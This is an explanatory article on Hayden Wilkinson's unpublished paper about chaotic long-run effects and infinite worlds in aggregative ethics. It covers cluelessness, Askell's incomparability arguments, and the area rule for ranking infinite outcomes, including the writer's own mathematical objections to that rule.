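# Chaos, Add Infinitum: chaotic effects, infinite worlds and undefined expected values

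## What problems do chaos and an infinite universe each pose for ethics?

*Chaos, add infinitum* is an unpublished paper by the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson. It concerns a difficulty for aggregative theories of ethics, which rank outcomes by adding up the value in them, wherever it occurs. An outcome here is a complete way the world could turn out, including its past and future. The best-known aggregative theory is utilitarianism, which adds up happiness and subtracts suffering. But the sum also matters to anyone who thinks that doing more good counts in favour of an act.

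The paper's abstract describes two problems and a third that arises when they are combined. Acts have long-lasting, unpredictable effects, so we usually can't say which of two acts will turn out better in the long run. And if the universe is infinite and contains infinitely many people, the totals that an aggregative theory compares are typically infinite or undefined. Philosophers have proposed a solution to each problem, but Wilkinson argues that these solutions fail when outcomes are infinite and also differ chaotically. The outcomes are then incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good either. Wilkinson also argues that a theory can still compare them if it accepts what the abstract calls "peculiar implications". In a talk on the same argument, Wilkinson said the main one is that the position of value in space and time has to matter.

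An expected value is an average over the outcomes an act might have, each weighted by its probability. In a finite world, chaos alone does not make this average undefined, though it can be undefined for other reasons, for instance when the possible prizes grow without limit as their probabilities shrink. In Wilkinson's argument, expected values become undefined only once the outcomes themselves are incomparable, which requires both chaos and an infinite universe.

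The paper has not appeared in print. Wilkinson gave a talk on it in San Francisco in 2019, at a conference of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as they can with the resources they have. Wilkinson's curriculum vitae, with entries up to 2024, lists the paper as "under review". Unlike two other papers on that list, it has no working-paper label from the Global Priorities Institute, the Oxford research centre where Wilkinson then worked. PhilArchive lists it as a manuscript, spelled "Chaos, ad infinitum", and Wilkinson's publication list on PhilPeople still named no journal for it in June 2026. The worked examples and the steps of the argument come from the talk, which Wilkinson described as a very simplified version of the view.

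### How small acts change the far future

Wilkinson's running example is a trolley problem. One person is tied to one track and five people to another, and you can stop only one trolley. If each life saved counts as one unit of value, saving the five makes the world 4 units better than saving the one would, and most people would give this as their reason for saving the five. A choice between two charities, one of which saves more lives, has the same structure.

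That head start of 4 includes only what happens on the tracks. The survivors go on to affect everything around them, including many chaotic systems, in which a small change grows into a large, lasting and unpredictable difference. Mathematicians call this sensitive dependence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) opens with the standard example, a butterfly in Argentina whose wingbeat leads to a tornado in Texas three weeks later.

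Wilkinson doubts that a butterfly could change the weather, since the viscosity of air may damp out such a small disturbance, but points out that a human breath releases 140 times as much kinetic energy. Someone who lives for another fifty years takes many breaths and emits carbon dioxide on every commute. As a result, the weather may differ for millennia, in ways that help some people and harm others.

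Human conception is even more sensitive. If someone is delayed by a second on the way home to conceive a child, a different sperm fertilises the egg. The child is a different person, with different descendants, all of whom will delay other people. In *Cluelessness*, Hilary Greaves (2016) observes that the few seconds spent helping an old lady across the road go on to affect the journeys of countless strangers, some of whom will conceive a child that day.

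The talk's most exotic example involves gravity. A person who stays alive keeps moving around, at most from one side of the planet to the other, and this slightly shifts the distribution of Earth's mass. The shift changes the tidal forces from other planets as though Earth had gained or lost up to six milligrams. Systems of three or more bodies are chaotic, so the effect grows. After 170 million years, Earth is about a metre from where it would have been if the person had died, and after 300 million, on Wilkinson's figures, it is a billion kilometres away.

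Those two figures imply a gap that grows tenfold about every eleven million years. The second figure can hardly be literal, because Earth's whole orbit is only some 300 million kilometres across. It extends the exponential growth past the point where Earth's position on that orbit has already become unpredictable. Wilkinson also equates the climatic effect of a 1,000-kilometre shift with that of all human-induced warming to date. That looks wrong by a factor of about a thousand, since moving Earth 1,000 kilometres further from the Sun cuts the sunlight it receives by roughly one part in 75,000. Neither error matters much to the argument, which needs only some lasting difference that nobody can foresee, and effects on who is conceived are enough to provide one. Any act also produces such a difference, even taking or not taking a breath.

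What does this do to the comparison between one life and five? Divide the future into *N* periods, and let *Z*₁, *Z*₂ and so on be the difference in value between the two outcomes in each period after the rescue. The total difference is then

4 + *Z*₁ + *Z*₂ + … + *Z*ₙ, with *n* = *N*.

Wilkinson treats the later differences as independent random variables, all with the same distribution and an average of zero. Their running total is a random walk. To put numbers on it, suppose that each step is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The walk then typically wanders about √*N* from where it began, and the normal approximation (which in effect splits exact ties evenly) gives these odds:

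| Steps | Typical size of the random part | Chance that saving five turns out better |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 65.5% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 51.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 50.2% |

A larger initial benefit only delays the drop toward 50%. If someone saves a million lives, the chance that this act still has the better outcome is down to about 50.4% after ten thousand trillion steps. Philosophers call it cluelessness when we have no idea which of two acts will have the better outcome in the long run.

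One older hope of escaping this problem is that the effects of an act die away like ripples on a pond, as G. E. Moore suggested and J. J. C. Smart later asserted. Greaves thinks conception rules this out, because the number of people whose existence depends on an act grows with each generation. Another hope is that the unforeseen effects, however large each one is, will cancel out. They do so only in part, and the expected size of the remainder grows with the square root of the number of steps. After ten thousand steps it is about 80 units, compared with a head start of 4.

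Alan Hájek thinks the problem is worse than cluelessness. In *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals* (2024), he doubts that there is any fact about how history would have gone if you had acted otherwise. Suppose you help the old lady instead of going to the pub. If conception is a matter of chance, Hájek thinks there is no true answer to which child would have been conceived next if you had gone to the pub. Greaves assumes determinism, but Hájek replies that this does not help, because "if you had gone to the pub" leaves open the exact millisecond of your arrival, and everything later depends on that. The random walk compares two definite outcomes, so anyone who uses it has to reject Hájek's view or work around it.

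### Why unpredictable effects can cancel in expectation

James Lenman turned cluelessness into an objection to consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends only on its consequences. As Burch-Brown summarizes him in *Clues for Consequentialists* (2014), Lenman holds that consequentialism cannot tell anyone what to do, since most of the consequences of our acts will always be hidden from us. Burch-Brown gives the statistical reply that we have good reason to believe certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, and can recommend acting on those patterns. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum that shares Lenman's title, *Consequentialism and cluelessness*, contains a more philosophical reply, that the question of what matters comes before the question of whether anyone can reliably track it. That reply may save consequentialism from refutation, but it gives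 the person beside the tracks no guidance about what to do.

Greaves separates two senses in which one act can be better than another. It is objectively better if its consequences are in fact better, and subjectively better if its expected value is higher. She largely agrees with the pessimists about the objective sense, accepting that nobody can be justified in being much more than 50% confident that one act is better than another. But she argues that unforeseen effects cancel out when we compare expected values. For any story in which helping the old lady leads to an additional murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, there is an equally plausible story in which failing to help her does. An agent with no evidence to favour either story should think them equally likely, so together they add nothing to the difference in expected value.

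In the trolley case, the reply means that each *Z* has an expected value of zero, so the expected difference is 4 + 0 + 0 + …, which is 4. It stays at 4 as the steps accumulate, even though the probability of actually doing better falls towards 1/2. These results are compatible because the possible totals are spread symmetrically around 4, and as the spread widens, less of the probability lies between 0 and 4.

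The weak point is the step from "no evidence either way" to "equally likely". It relies on some version of the principle of indifference, which Lenman and many philosophers of probability reject. They usually object that the principle gives different answers depending on how one divides up the possibilities. Suppose you know only that someone is about to take a book with a single-coloured cover from a shelf. The principle suggests a probability of one half for red if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but a much lower one if they are red, blue, yellow and each of the other colours.

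Greaves accepts that an unrestricted principle of indifference is false, at least if it applies wherever we lack evidence, but she denies that anyone can do without such reasoning altogether. A person who knows only that a coin has two sides should surely give heads a probability of one half, and the usual analysis of a medical trial starts from a "flat" prior, which is also a form of indifference. She admits that nobody has yet formulated the correct restriction. Still, a pair of stories that differ only in which act comes first in the causal chain looks like a very clear case for applying the principle.

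Many real choices instead involve what Greaves calls complex cluelessness, where there is some reason to think that the unforeseen effects of one act will be systematically better, some reason to think the same of the other act, and no clear way to weigh the reasons. Her example is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes insecticide-treated bednets. The standard estimate of its cost-effectiveness counts the deaths of young children that the nets prevent. Preventing those deaths also changes the size of the population for generations. That effect may be far larger in aggregate, and whether it is good depends on whether the world has too many people or too few. The arguments for those two views are not symmetrical, and no plausible principle requires an agent to give them equal weight merely because the debate is unresolved. Greaves tentatively explores the idea that someone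 in this position should hold a set of probability functions instead of one. Each function yields its own expected values, so which act is better may depend on the function used.

By this standard the trolley case is less simple than it looks. Saving five people instead of one also leaves the population larger by four, and effects on population size are what trouble Greaves about bednets. So it is an assumption that the random steps average zero in this case. Wilkinson grants that some acts have systematic effects and says that the model covers only symmetrical ones, such as the effects of taking a breath. The model allows for a general upward trend in human welfare, as long as the act is as likely to change the future for the better as for the worse. Yim, in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, which would weaken Greaves's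 reply. Wilkinson, however, takes her reply to be sound for finite worlds and asks whether it still holds in infinite ones.

### Why infinite totals cannot be compared

An infinite universe poses a problem for ethics even if acts have no chaotic effects. Suppose the universe contains infinitely many happy people whatever anyone does. The total value is then infinite whether you save the one or the five, and neither infinity is larger. If there are also infinitely many miserable people, the total is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. Bostrom (2011), in *Infinite Ethics*, calls this a threat of paralysis because aggregative theories, together with some plausible assumptions, seem to imply that it is always ethically indifferent what you do.

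*Longtermism in an Infinite World* (Tarsney and Wilkinson, 2023) gives an example that shows the problem with comparing infinite totals. Take two outcomes with the same infinite set of locations, where a location is anything value is assigned to before it is summed, such as a person or a position in space and time. Every location has value 1 in the first outcome and value 2 in the second. Nearly everyone would call the second better, but both totals are infinite, so comparing totals makes the outcomes equal.

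A rule called Sum of Differences avoids this problem. It takes each location's value in the first outcome minus its value in the second, then adds up these differences across all locations. If the sum is positive, the first outcome is better; if it is zero, they are equally good. A location that does not exist in one of the outcomes counts as 0 there. In the trolley case, with chaos set aside, saving the five makes five people better off by 1 each and one person worse off by 1, and the difference for everybody else in the infinite universe is 0. The sum is 4, as in a finite world. Tarsney and Wilkinson, who use this name for the rule, report that almost every proposal for extending impartial, additive theories to infinite worlds implies it.

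The rule applies only if the sum is the same whatever order the differences are added in, because a set of people has no built-in order. This is always true when only finitely many differences are nonzero. It fails when there are infinitely many +1s and infinitely many −1s. If they are added alternately, starting with +1, the running total alternates between 1 and 0, but if two +1s are added for every −1, it grows without limit.

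Neither problem alone removes the reason to save the five. But an act with endless chaotic effects would make infinitely many locations better and infinitely many worse, and the rule does not rank the outcomes in that case. Wilkinson further argues that this is because the outcomes really are incomparable. If so, expected values are undefined, because there are no comparable values to average.

### Can an act have infinitely many effects?

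For that to happen, there must be infinitely many locations in the causal future of an act, the region of space and time that the act can affect. This is a much stronger assumption than that the universe as a whole is infinite, which is where most discussions of infinite ethics start. Wilkinson (2022), for instance, in *Aggregation in an Infinite, Relativistic Universe*, thinks current physics makes it likely that the universe is infinitely large and contains infinitely many morally valuable events. But people in galaxies that no signal from Earth will ever reach are exactly as well off whichever trolley you stop, so they add only zeros to the sum of differences, even if there are infinitely many of them.

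The talk says briefly that some leading theories of cosmology give us an infinite future. Tarsney and Wilkinson are more guarded, and see "substantial empirical reason" to believe that our acts can affect only a finite part of even an infinite universe. Within a finite time, the universe will reach heat death, a state in which life as we know it is no longer possible. Since no causal influence travels faster than light, an act can reach only a finite volume before then, with finite room for anything of value.

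"Chaos, Add Infinitum" counters this with several hypotheses on which valuable events in our causal future never run out. Events in our universe might influence other universes, as in the physicist Lee Smolin's model of cosmological natural selection. A future civilisation might find a way to perform infinitely many computations in a finite time, and so simulate infinitely many minds. Or life might reappear by chance after heat death. On some versions of the dominant cosmological model, random fluctuations continue for ever and occasionally produce a working brain (known as a Boltzmann brain), a civilisation or even a galaxy. Present acts could change when and how these fluctuations occur, because the fluctuations are sensitive to subtle changes in gravity and electric fields.

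Tarsney and Wilkinson do not regard any of these as established physics, and they place an infinite causal future "on a much weaker footing" than an infinite universe. They consider Boltzmann brains the best candidate by a significant margin. Boltzmann brains are also the candidate that suits the argument from chaos, since nobody could predict which brains would result from stopping one trolley instead of the other. But only some versions of the cosmological model imply them, and that implication may well be a reason to reject those versions.

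The problem remains even if we doubt the physics. Tarsney and Wilkinson point out that if an agent gives any positive probability to an infinite future, the expected total value of every available act is infinite or undefined. So even someone who thinks Boltzmann brains are very unlikely needs a way to compare acts that does not start by adding up all the value in the world.

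## Why does chaos make infinite outcomes incomparable?

Sum of Differences does not rank two outcomes when each is better for infinitely many people. To show that this problem isn't limited to one rule, Wilkinson sorts the possible rules into three families by the information about outcomes they use.

On a strongly impartial view, an outcome's ranking depends only on how many people have each level of value. On a weakly impartial view, the comparison between two outcomes depends only on how many people have each pair of values across them, such as 1 in the first outcome and 0 in the second. On both kinds of view, it doesn't matter who the people are or where and when they live. On a position-dependent view, where or when value occurs can affect which outcome is better. Wilkinson sets aside views on which other features of people matter, such as hair colour, because those features seem even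 less relevant than position.

### Infinitely many people at every level

Strong impartiality is a natural starting point because it holds whenever we add up value in a finite world. If two outcomes each contain three people at level 5 and two at level 1, their totals are the same whoever those people are. Wilkinson attributes views of this kind about infinite worlds to the philosophers Ralf Bader and Matthew Clark.

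Chaos makes strongly impartial views useless for choosing between acts. Nobody can foresee how well any particular future person will fare, so Wilkinson models each future life as a random draw, with some chance of every level of value between the worst and the best possible for a human life. After infinitely many draws, infinitely many people are at every level, whether you save the one or the five. Adding five people to infinitely many gives the same number as adding one, so all the outcomes have the same number of people at each level. A strongly impartial view therefore counts them as equally good. Their expected values are equal too, so on such a view you never have a reason to save anyone.

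The model requires slightly more than some chance of every welfare level for each person. The chances must not shrink too quickly from person to person. If the first future person had a 1/2 chance of a wonderful life, the next a 1/4 chance, the next 1/8 and so on, we should expect only one wonderful life in the whole infinite future. Welfare levels must also come in steps, however small, because a continuous scale has more points than a countably infinite population could occupy. I doubt that either condition helps the defender much. That somebody in one outcome has a welfare of exactly 0.7312, and nobody in the other does, is hardly a plausible reason to prefer it.

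Strongly impartial views have odd implications even without chaos. Wilkinson (2020), in *Infinite aggregation*, compares an infinite line of people with values 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on to the same people with values 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 and so on. Both outcomes have infinitely many people at each of the two levels, so they are equally good on these views. But the first is better for the third person, the seventh and infinitely many others, and worse for nobody. Treating the two as equally good therefore violates Pareto, the principle that if two outcomes contain the same people, one that is better for some and worse for none is better. Tarsney and Wilkinson report that Bader's and Clark's proposals both violate Pareto, whatever one takes the locations of value to be.

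### The four-world argument

A weakly impartial view can avoid that mistake. Across the two versions of the line, infinitely many people have the pair (1, 0) and nobody has the pair (0, 1), so a view based on these pairs can rank the first version as better. Sum of Differences, applied to people, is weakly impartial. Wilkinson assumes that any plausible view that is weakly but not strongly impartial will satisfy Pareto, as all such views in the literature do.

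The argument against these views comes from Amanda Askell's doctoral thesis, *Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics* (2018). Wilkinson's version starts with a choice between saving two people, each of whose rescue leads to an entirely different future population. In World 1, Person 1 lives, and the future contains two infinite groups: A, whose members all have value 1, and C, whose members all have value 0. In World 2, Person 2 lives, and the future contains B, whose members all have value 1, and D, whose members all have value 0. The table splits each group into two infinite halves and adds four more worlds. A dash means those people never exist in that world.

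| World | Person 1 | Person 2 | A₁ | A₂ | C₁ | C₂ | B₁ | B₂ | D₁ | D₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – | – | – | – |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | – | – | – | – | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | – | – | – | – | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | – | – | – | – |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | – | – | – | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | – | – | – |

Suppose that World 1 is at least as good as World 2. World 3 is World 2 with half of B made worse off, so by Pareto it is worse than World 2. World 4 is World 1 with half of C made better off, so by Pareto it is better than World 1.

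Now compare World 3 with World 4. One person at the tracks has 1 in World 3 and 0 in World 4, and one has the reverse. Infinitely many people exist only in World 3 with value 1, and infinitely many exist only there with value 0. The same is true of World 4. These are exactly the numbers we get when we compare World 1 with World 2, so a weakly impartial view has to rank the two pairs in the same way. If World 1 is at least as good as World 2, then World 3 is at least as good as World 4. Writing ≥ for "at least as good as" and > for "better than", we have

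World 1 ≥ World 2 > World 3 ≥ World 4 > World 1.

If betterness is transitive, World 1 is better than itself. That is absurd, so World 1 is not at least as good as World 2.

The last two rows take care of the other direction. World 5 improves half of D in World 2, and World 6 worsens half of A in World 1. The comparison of World 5 with World 6 again has the same numbers as that of World 1 with World 2. So if World 2 is at least as good as World 1, then World 6 is at least as good as World 5, and

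World 2 ≥ World 1 > World 6 ≥ World 5 > World 2.

Neither of the original worlds is at least as good as the other, so they are incomparable. The argument works because half of an infinite group has as many members as the whole group. In a finite world, improving half of C would change the number of people at each level, so the pairs would no longer match.

Askell's own version has four premises. Two are Pareto and transitivity. The third is that we must rank two pairs of worlds the same way if the pairs differ only in which people lead which lives. The fourth is that for any way of reassigning the lives, there is a possible pair of worlds in which people lead them that way. Anyone who rejects the third premise must hold that an outcome can be better just because Obama does well in it, rather than somebody else with an exactly similar life.

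Askell's version also applies to more views than the talk's version does. The reassigned lives keep their places in space and time, so the two pairs match in position as well as in number. The conclusion therefore applies even to views on which position matters, as long as they satisfy Pareto for people. Askell accepts that incomparability is everywhere. In *Infinite aggregation*, Wilkinson gives up Pareto for people instead.

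This reasoning doesn't involve chance, and the same argument applies to cases without chaos. In one of Wilkinson's examples, you must let either every second or every fifth person in an infinite line be killed. The second person dies only in the first outcome and the fifth person only in the second, so each outcome is better for infinitely many people, and a similar rearrangement makes them incomparable. Most of us would think it clearly worse to let every second person be killed. Calling the outcomes incomparable is just as implausible if the alternative is to let every ninety-ninth person be killed.

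Chaos makes our everyday choices resemble this strange one. It also satisfies a condition of Askell's results, which is that both worlds have infinitely many people at the same highest and lowest levels. The results do not cover, for example, a comparison between a world with infinitely many people at levels 4 and 1 and a world with infinitely many at levels 3 and 2. If future lives are random draws from the same range, both worlds meet the condition and the argument applies.

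### One life against five

So far, each side has had one survivor. Let World 1 be the outcome of saving the one and World 2 the outcome of saving the five. The first cycle still works. World 3 must have one survivor at the tracks, as World 1 does, so four of the five die there, which only makes it worse than before. World 4 must have five survivors, which only makes it better. So saving the one is not at least as good as saving the five.

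The second cycle fails, however. It requires World 5 to be better than World 2, where five people survive, but World 5 must also have a single survivor. That makes it worse for four people, so Pareto no longer ranks it above World 2. The argument therefore doesn't rule out that saving the five could be better.

This gap closes if we also assume that a benefit of 1 to each of infinitely many people outweighs the loss of four lives. World 5 is then better than World 2, because half of D gains, and World 6 is worse than World 1 for the corresponding reason. The assumption follows from Sum of Differences, so most people who work on infinite worlds already accept it. Askell uses a very similar principle to extend the incomparability results to worlds that differ by a finite amount in this way.

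Alternatively, we could suppose that infinitely many people exist in both outcomes and chaos improves some of their lives and worsens others. If infinitely many have the pair (1, 0) and infinitely many have (0, 1), then adding one or five more people to either group doesn't change its size, and Pareto is enough. But this supposition is hard to reconcile with chaos's effects on who is conceived. After some generations, nearly everyone alive would be a different person, so only finitely many people would exist in both outcomes.

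Askell's "cyclic argument" avoids both assumptions. It uses a longer chain of three or more pairs of worlds, and the reassignment can include people who exist in neither of the original worlds. In the trolley case, the five survivors can then swap places with future people, of whom there are infinitely many at each level, and three pairs are enough to derive a contradiction from Pareto alone. I think this is the best argument because it allows the two future populations to be completely different. Wilkinson says the result holds even without Pareto, given a few extra empirical assumptions, but did not state them in the talk.

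### Keeping a running total

If it matters when value occurs, we can add up the differences in order of time. Wilkinson's simplest example of a position-dependent view is the overtaking rule. Under this rule, we keep a running total, starting at the moment of choice, of how far one outcome is ahead of the other. The first outcome is better if, after some time, it is always ahead. A similar rule handles the infinite line, where we count outwards from the front. Eight of every ten people survive if every fifth person is killed, but only five of every ten survive if every second person is killed, so the first outcome moves ahead and stays ahead.

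With chaotic effects, the running total is the random walk from the trolley case, with its head start of 4. Such a walk is recurrent, meaning that it returns to zero infinitely often. To see why, suppose each step is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the walk stops when the lead reaches 100 or 0. The steps are fair, so the average lead must stay at 4. If *p* is the probability of reaching 100 first, then 100*p* = 4 and *p* is 4%. The probability of reaching 1,000 first is 0.4%, and it keeps falling towards zero as the target rises. So the lead eventually runs out, with probability 1. Even a head start of a million lives has only a one in a million chance of growing to a trillion before it disappears.

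Once the total is at zero, the next step is equally likely to put either outcome ahead, and by the same reasoning, the total then returns to zero. Over an infinite future, each outcome moves ahead infinitely often, so neither stays ahead for good, and the overtaking rule ranks neither above the other. In a finite future, the walk would stop, and one outcome would almost always be ahead when it did.

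*Infinite aggregation* gives the same result for a related rule that adds up value outwards from a point in space and time. Wilkinson stresses that the rule compares definite outcomes, not gambles. The random variables are used only to describe a typical pair of outcomes, in which which outcome has the higher running total keeps switching forever. Under this rule, each act therefore has zero chance of turning out better than the other, compared with roughly 50% in a long finite future. According to the talk, most, but not all, other position-dependent views fail for similar reasons.

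The argument so far assumes, as in the trolley case, that the later differences average zero. An audience member asked Wilkinson what would happen if good acts were more likely to have good consequences than bad ones. Wilkinson answered that we could then say that an act with a consistently good effect is better. The overtaking rule gives the same result. Suppose that each step changes the lead by +1 with probability 50.5% and by −1 with probability 49.5%, so that the lead grows by an average of 0.01 per step. After 10,000 steps this drift adds 100 to the lead, about the same as the typical random variation. After a million steps it adds 10,000, while the typical random variation is only about 1,000. The act that saves the five still has a 92% chance of losing its lead at some point, but it loses it only finitely many times and then stays ahead permanently.

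But the good effect has to last forever. If it fades after ten thousand years, the walk starts from a higher point but still returns to zero. A steady effect in the wrong direction would eventually put the rescue of the five permanently behind, however large its head start. On weakly impartial views that satisfy Pareto, even a steady benefit doesn't help if infinitely many people still end up worse off. For example, killing every fifth person instead of every second is a steady improvement, but the outcomes are still incomparable on those views.

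### From incomparable outcomes to undefined expected values

Greaves's reply to cluelessness compares acts by their expected values. In Wilkinson's account, this works in a finite world because one of the outcomes will in fact be better by some amount, and we can average over those amounts. To calculate an expected value, we need a number for how good each outcome is. If two outcomes had such numbers, one number would be at least as large as the other, so the outcomes would be comparable. Incomparable outcomes therefore cannot both have such numbers, and we cannot calculate an expected value from them.

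The problem arises even for a single act. Saving the five could lead to any of a vast number of futures, which differ from one another as chaotically as they differ from the futures in which you save the one. The problem also remains when chaotic futures are unlikely. If they have a 1% probability and finite futures with ordinary totals have the other 99%, the expected value still includes an undefined term, so it is undefined too.

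Every later difference still has an expected value of zero, so Greaves's calculation, 4 + 0 + 0 + …, still gives the expected running total at any given date. But the running total never settles down as the dates go on, so there is no final total whose expected value could be 4. One could compare acts directly by these expected running totals, without ranking their outcomes, but that is a different theory from the one Greaves used and needs its own defence.

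A rule that ranked chaotic outcomes would make them comparable, but it would not by itself restore expected values, which also require a measure of how much better one outcome is than another. Wilkinson (2020), in *Infinite aggregation and risk*, points out that existing proposals for infinite worlds give conditions under which one outcome is better than another but do not provide this measure.

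## Can outcomes be compared if it matters where and when value occurs?

Wilkinson's own rule uses the same running total as the overtaking rule. The overtaking rule ranks one outcome above another only if its total moves ahead and stays ahead, which chaotic effects prevent. But an outcome might still be ahead most of the time, or by larger amounts, and Wilkinson proposes to count this in its favour.

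### The area rule

We can plot the running total against time, so that the line is above zero whenever the outcome of saving the five is ahead. We then measure the area between the line and zero, counting area below zero as negative. Saving the five has the better outcome if this area grows towards plus infinity over time, and saving the one does if it falls towards minus infinity.

Wilkinson motivates the rule by imagining that we stop counting at a random time. Suppose the running total over six periods is 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 and −1, so the area is 9. If we stopped in one of those periods at random, the five would be ahead by 1.5 on average, which is the area divided by the number of periods.

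In *Infinite aggregation*, Wilkinson states the rule more exactly and adds that two outcomes are equally good if the area stays within finite bounds. If the area neither stays within finite bounds nor tends to positive or negative infinity, the rule doesn't rank the outcomes.

The paper's holiday example shows how this helps in a case without chaos. A queen must choose between two dates, half a year apart, for an annual holiday that her people will celebrate forever. Each celebration has a value of 1, except that choosing the later date raises the first one to 1.01. The earlier date is ahead by 1 after its first holiday, behind by 0.01 half a year later, ahead by 0.99 half a year after that, and so on. Neither date stays ahead, so the overtaking rule doesn't rank them. But the area grows by nearly half a unit every year in the earlier date's favour, so the earlier date is better. Wilkinson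 grants that this may be counterintuitive, but points out that delaying the holiday by a full year would remove one celebration from the world.

### Does the area settle on one side?

For the random walk in the trolley case, the area becomes enormous but keeps changing sign. This contradicts Wilkinson's claim in the talk that for chaotic outcomes the area is "guaranteed to diverge to positive or negative infinity", with a 50% chance of each. If that were true, one outcome would always be better, though nobody could know which.

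After *n* steps, the area is

4*n* + *nZ*₁ + (*n* − 1)*Z*₂ + … + *Z*ₙ.

The head start of 4 counts once in every period. The first random step also affects every period, the second affects all but one, and so on. If each step is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the random part has a variance of *n*(*n* + 1)(2*n* + 1)/6. Its typical size therefore grows in proportion to *n*√*n*, while the contribution of the head start grows only in proportion to *n*. The normal approximation gives these odds:

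| Steps | Area from the head start | Standard deviation of the random part | Chance that the area is positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 400 | 582 | 75.4% |
| 10,000 | 40,000 | 577,000 | 52.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 4 million | 577 million | 50.3% |

These are the odds at a single date, so we can't yet infer from them whether the area eventually settles on one side. In 1992, the mathematician Yakov Sinai proved that, for steps of +1 and −1 without a head start, the probability that the area stays below zero throughout the first *n* steps shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*^(1/4). Dembo, Ding and Gao proved the same in *Persistence of iterated partial sums* (2012) for any independent, identically distributed random steps with an average of zero and a finite variance.

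The result also holds for any fixed level other than zero. Since the probability tends to zero, the area will, with probability 1, rise above any level we name at some point and, by symmetry, fall below it at another.

A head start doesn't change this. The running total eventually returns to zero, and by then the area is some finite number, say 5,000. The walk then continues as if it had no head start, so at some point the area added since then will fall below −5,000, making the total area negative. Later the total area will become positive again, and it will keep changing sign forever.

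We can see why by cutting the walk into pieces at its returns to zero. Within each piece, the running total stays above zero or stays below zero, with equal probability. Each piece therefore adds a positive or negative area, independently of the earlier pieces. At the moments of return, the total area is a random walk with symmetric steps, so it has no tendency to go off in one direction.

The sign changes do become very rare. The chance that the running total stays on one side for *n* steps shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, so making it ten times smaller takes about 100 times as many steps. For the area, it takes about 10,000 times as many, so a plot of a simulated walk could easily make it look as if the area has settled on one side for good. Aurzada and Simon (2012), in *Persistence probabilities & exponents*, report a similar relationship for a range of random processes and conjecture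 that it holds much more widely.

*Infinite aggregation* supports the claim with Lipkin's result that the probability of finding the area between any two fixed bounds tends to zero. But that result allows the area to keep changing sign forever. The sequence 1, −2, 3, −4 and so on also leaves any fixed bounds, yet it tends to neither positive nor negative infinity. So under the rule in *Infinite aggregation*, typical chaotic outcomes are neither better nor worse than one another, nor equally good, which is the incomparability Wilkinson wanted to avoid.

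In the paper, the area must diverge "unconditionally", a word mathematicians usually use for sums that behave the same way whatever order the terms are added in. This stricter reading doesn't help, because each outcome is ahead for an infinite time and accumulates an infinite area of its own. It would also stop the rule from ranking the two holiday dates.

This refutes the rule in the talk and the 2020 paper, but Wilkinson may have a different version in the manuscript. The abstract of *Chaos, add infinitum* mentions a solution without stating it.

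### Could another rule do better?

A more general obstacle, however, is that Wilkinson wants any rule to satisfy Finite Anonymity, the principle that swapping the values at two locations leaves an outcome equally good. Repeated swaps can rearrange the values at any finite number of locations, so the principle implies that these rearrangements also leave the outcome equally good. *Infinite aggregation* treats Finite Anonymity as the core of impartiality.

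Suppose a rule satisfies Finite Anonymity for positions and compares outcomes by the differences between them. Then reordering finitely many of the random steps cannot change whether the first outcome is better. If the steps are independent and have the same distribution, the Hewitt–Savage zero–one law implies that the probability that the first outcome is better is either 0 or 1. The 50–50 split that Wilkinson describes is therefore impossible under such a rule.

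Without a head start, the two outcomes are equally likely to be better, by symmetry. They can't both be better with probability 1, so both probabilities are 0. With a head start of 4 and steps of +1 or −1, there is a 1/16 chance that the first four steps are all −1 and cancel the head start. So if either outcome were better with probability 1 despite the head start, it would also be better with probability 1 without one, which symmetry rules out.

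This argument assumes that the rule gives these events well-defined probabilities, as any rule usable in practice presumably would. It also relies on the simple model of chaos. If the later differences had a lasting tendency in one direction, or faded quickly enough, some rules could rank the outcomes.

Wilkinson accepts that no satisfactory rule compares every possible pair of outcomes. The economists William Zame and Luc Lauwers showed that nobody can construct a complete and transitive ranking that satisfies both Pareto and Finite Anonymity. Wilkinson therefore aims only to compare the outcomes in every choice that real agents will ever face. But if ordinary choices have the kind of chaotic effects in the model, their outcomes remain incomparable.

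### Would comparability be enough?

Suppose the area did diverge, with a 50% chance of going to either side. According to the talk, we could then "possibly" use expected values to say that saving the five is better. But if we take the area as the difference in value, it is plus infinity or minus infinity, each with probability 1/2. Its expected value is then infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

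We could instead count a better outcome as +1 and a worse one as −1. The expected value is then defined, but it is zero, so it gives no reason to save the five. A head start of a million lives would not change this, because on Wilkinson's account the odds are 50–50 whatever the size of the head start.

*Infinite aggregation* compares these odds to the ones we face in a long finite future. But in the finite case the expected difference is still 4, and ranking infinite outcomes isn't enough to restore it. Wilkinson says the paper covers only which outcomes are better and leaves decisions under uncertainty to separate work.

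### Adding up value across space

So far the rule has counted value only in order of time. That is not enough if infinitely many people are alive at once, since even the first period could then contain an infinite sum. Wilkinson's fuller view is a form of expansionism, which adds up value within an ever-larger region of space and time.

We choose a starting point and draw a ball around it in four dimensions, three of space and one of time. Then we add up the differences in value between the outcomes inside the ball as its radius grows. The running total and the area under its graph now depend on the radius instead of the date. One outcome is better only if the calculation ranks it higher from every starting point.

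The last requirement prevents the ranking from depending on who is acting. In the talk, Wilkinson imagined two people on opposite sides of a room whose acts would have exactly the same consequences, and said it would be "slightly crazy" if one ought to do the opposite of the other. Wilkinson said the requirement weakens the view, but not by much.

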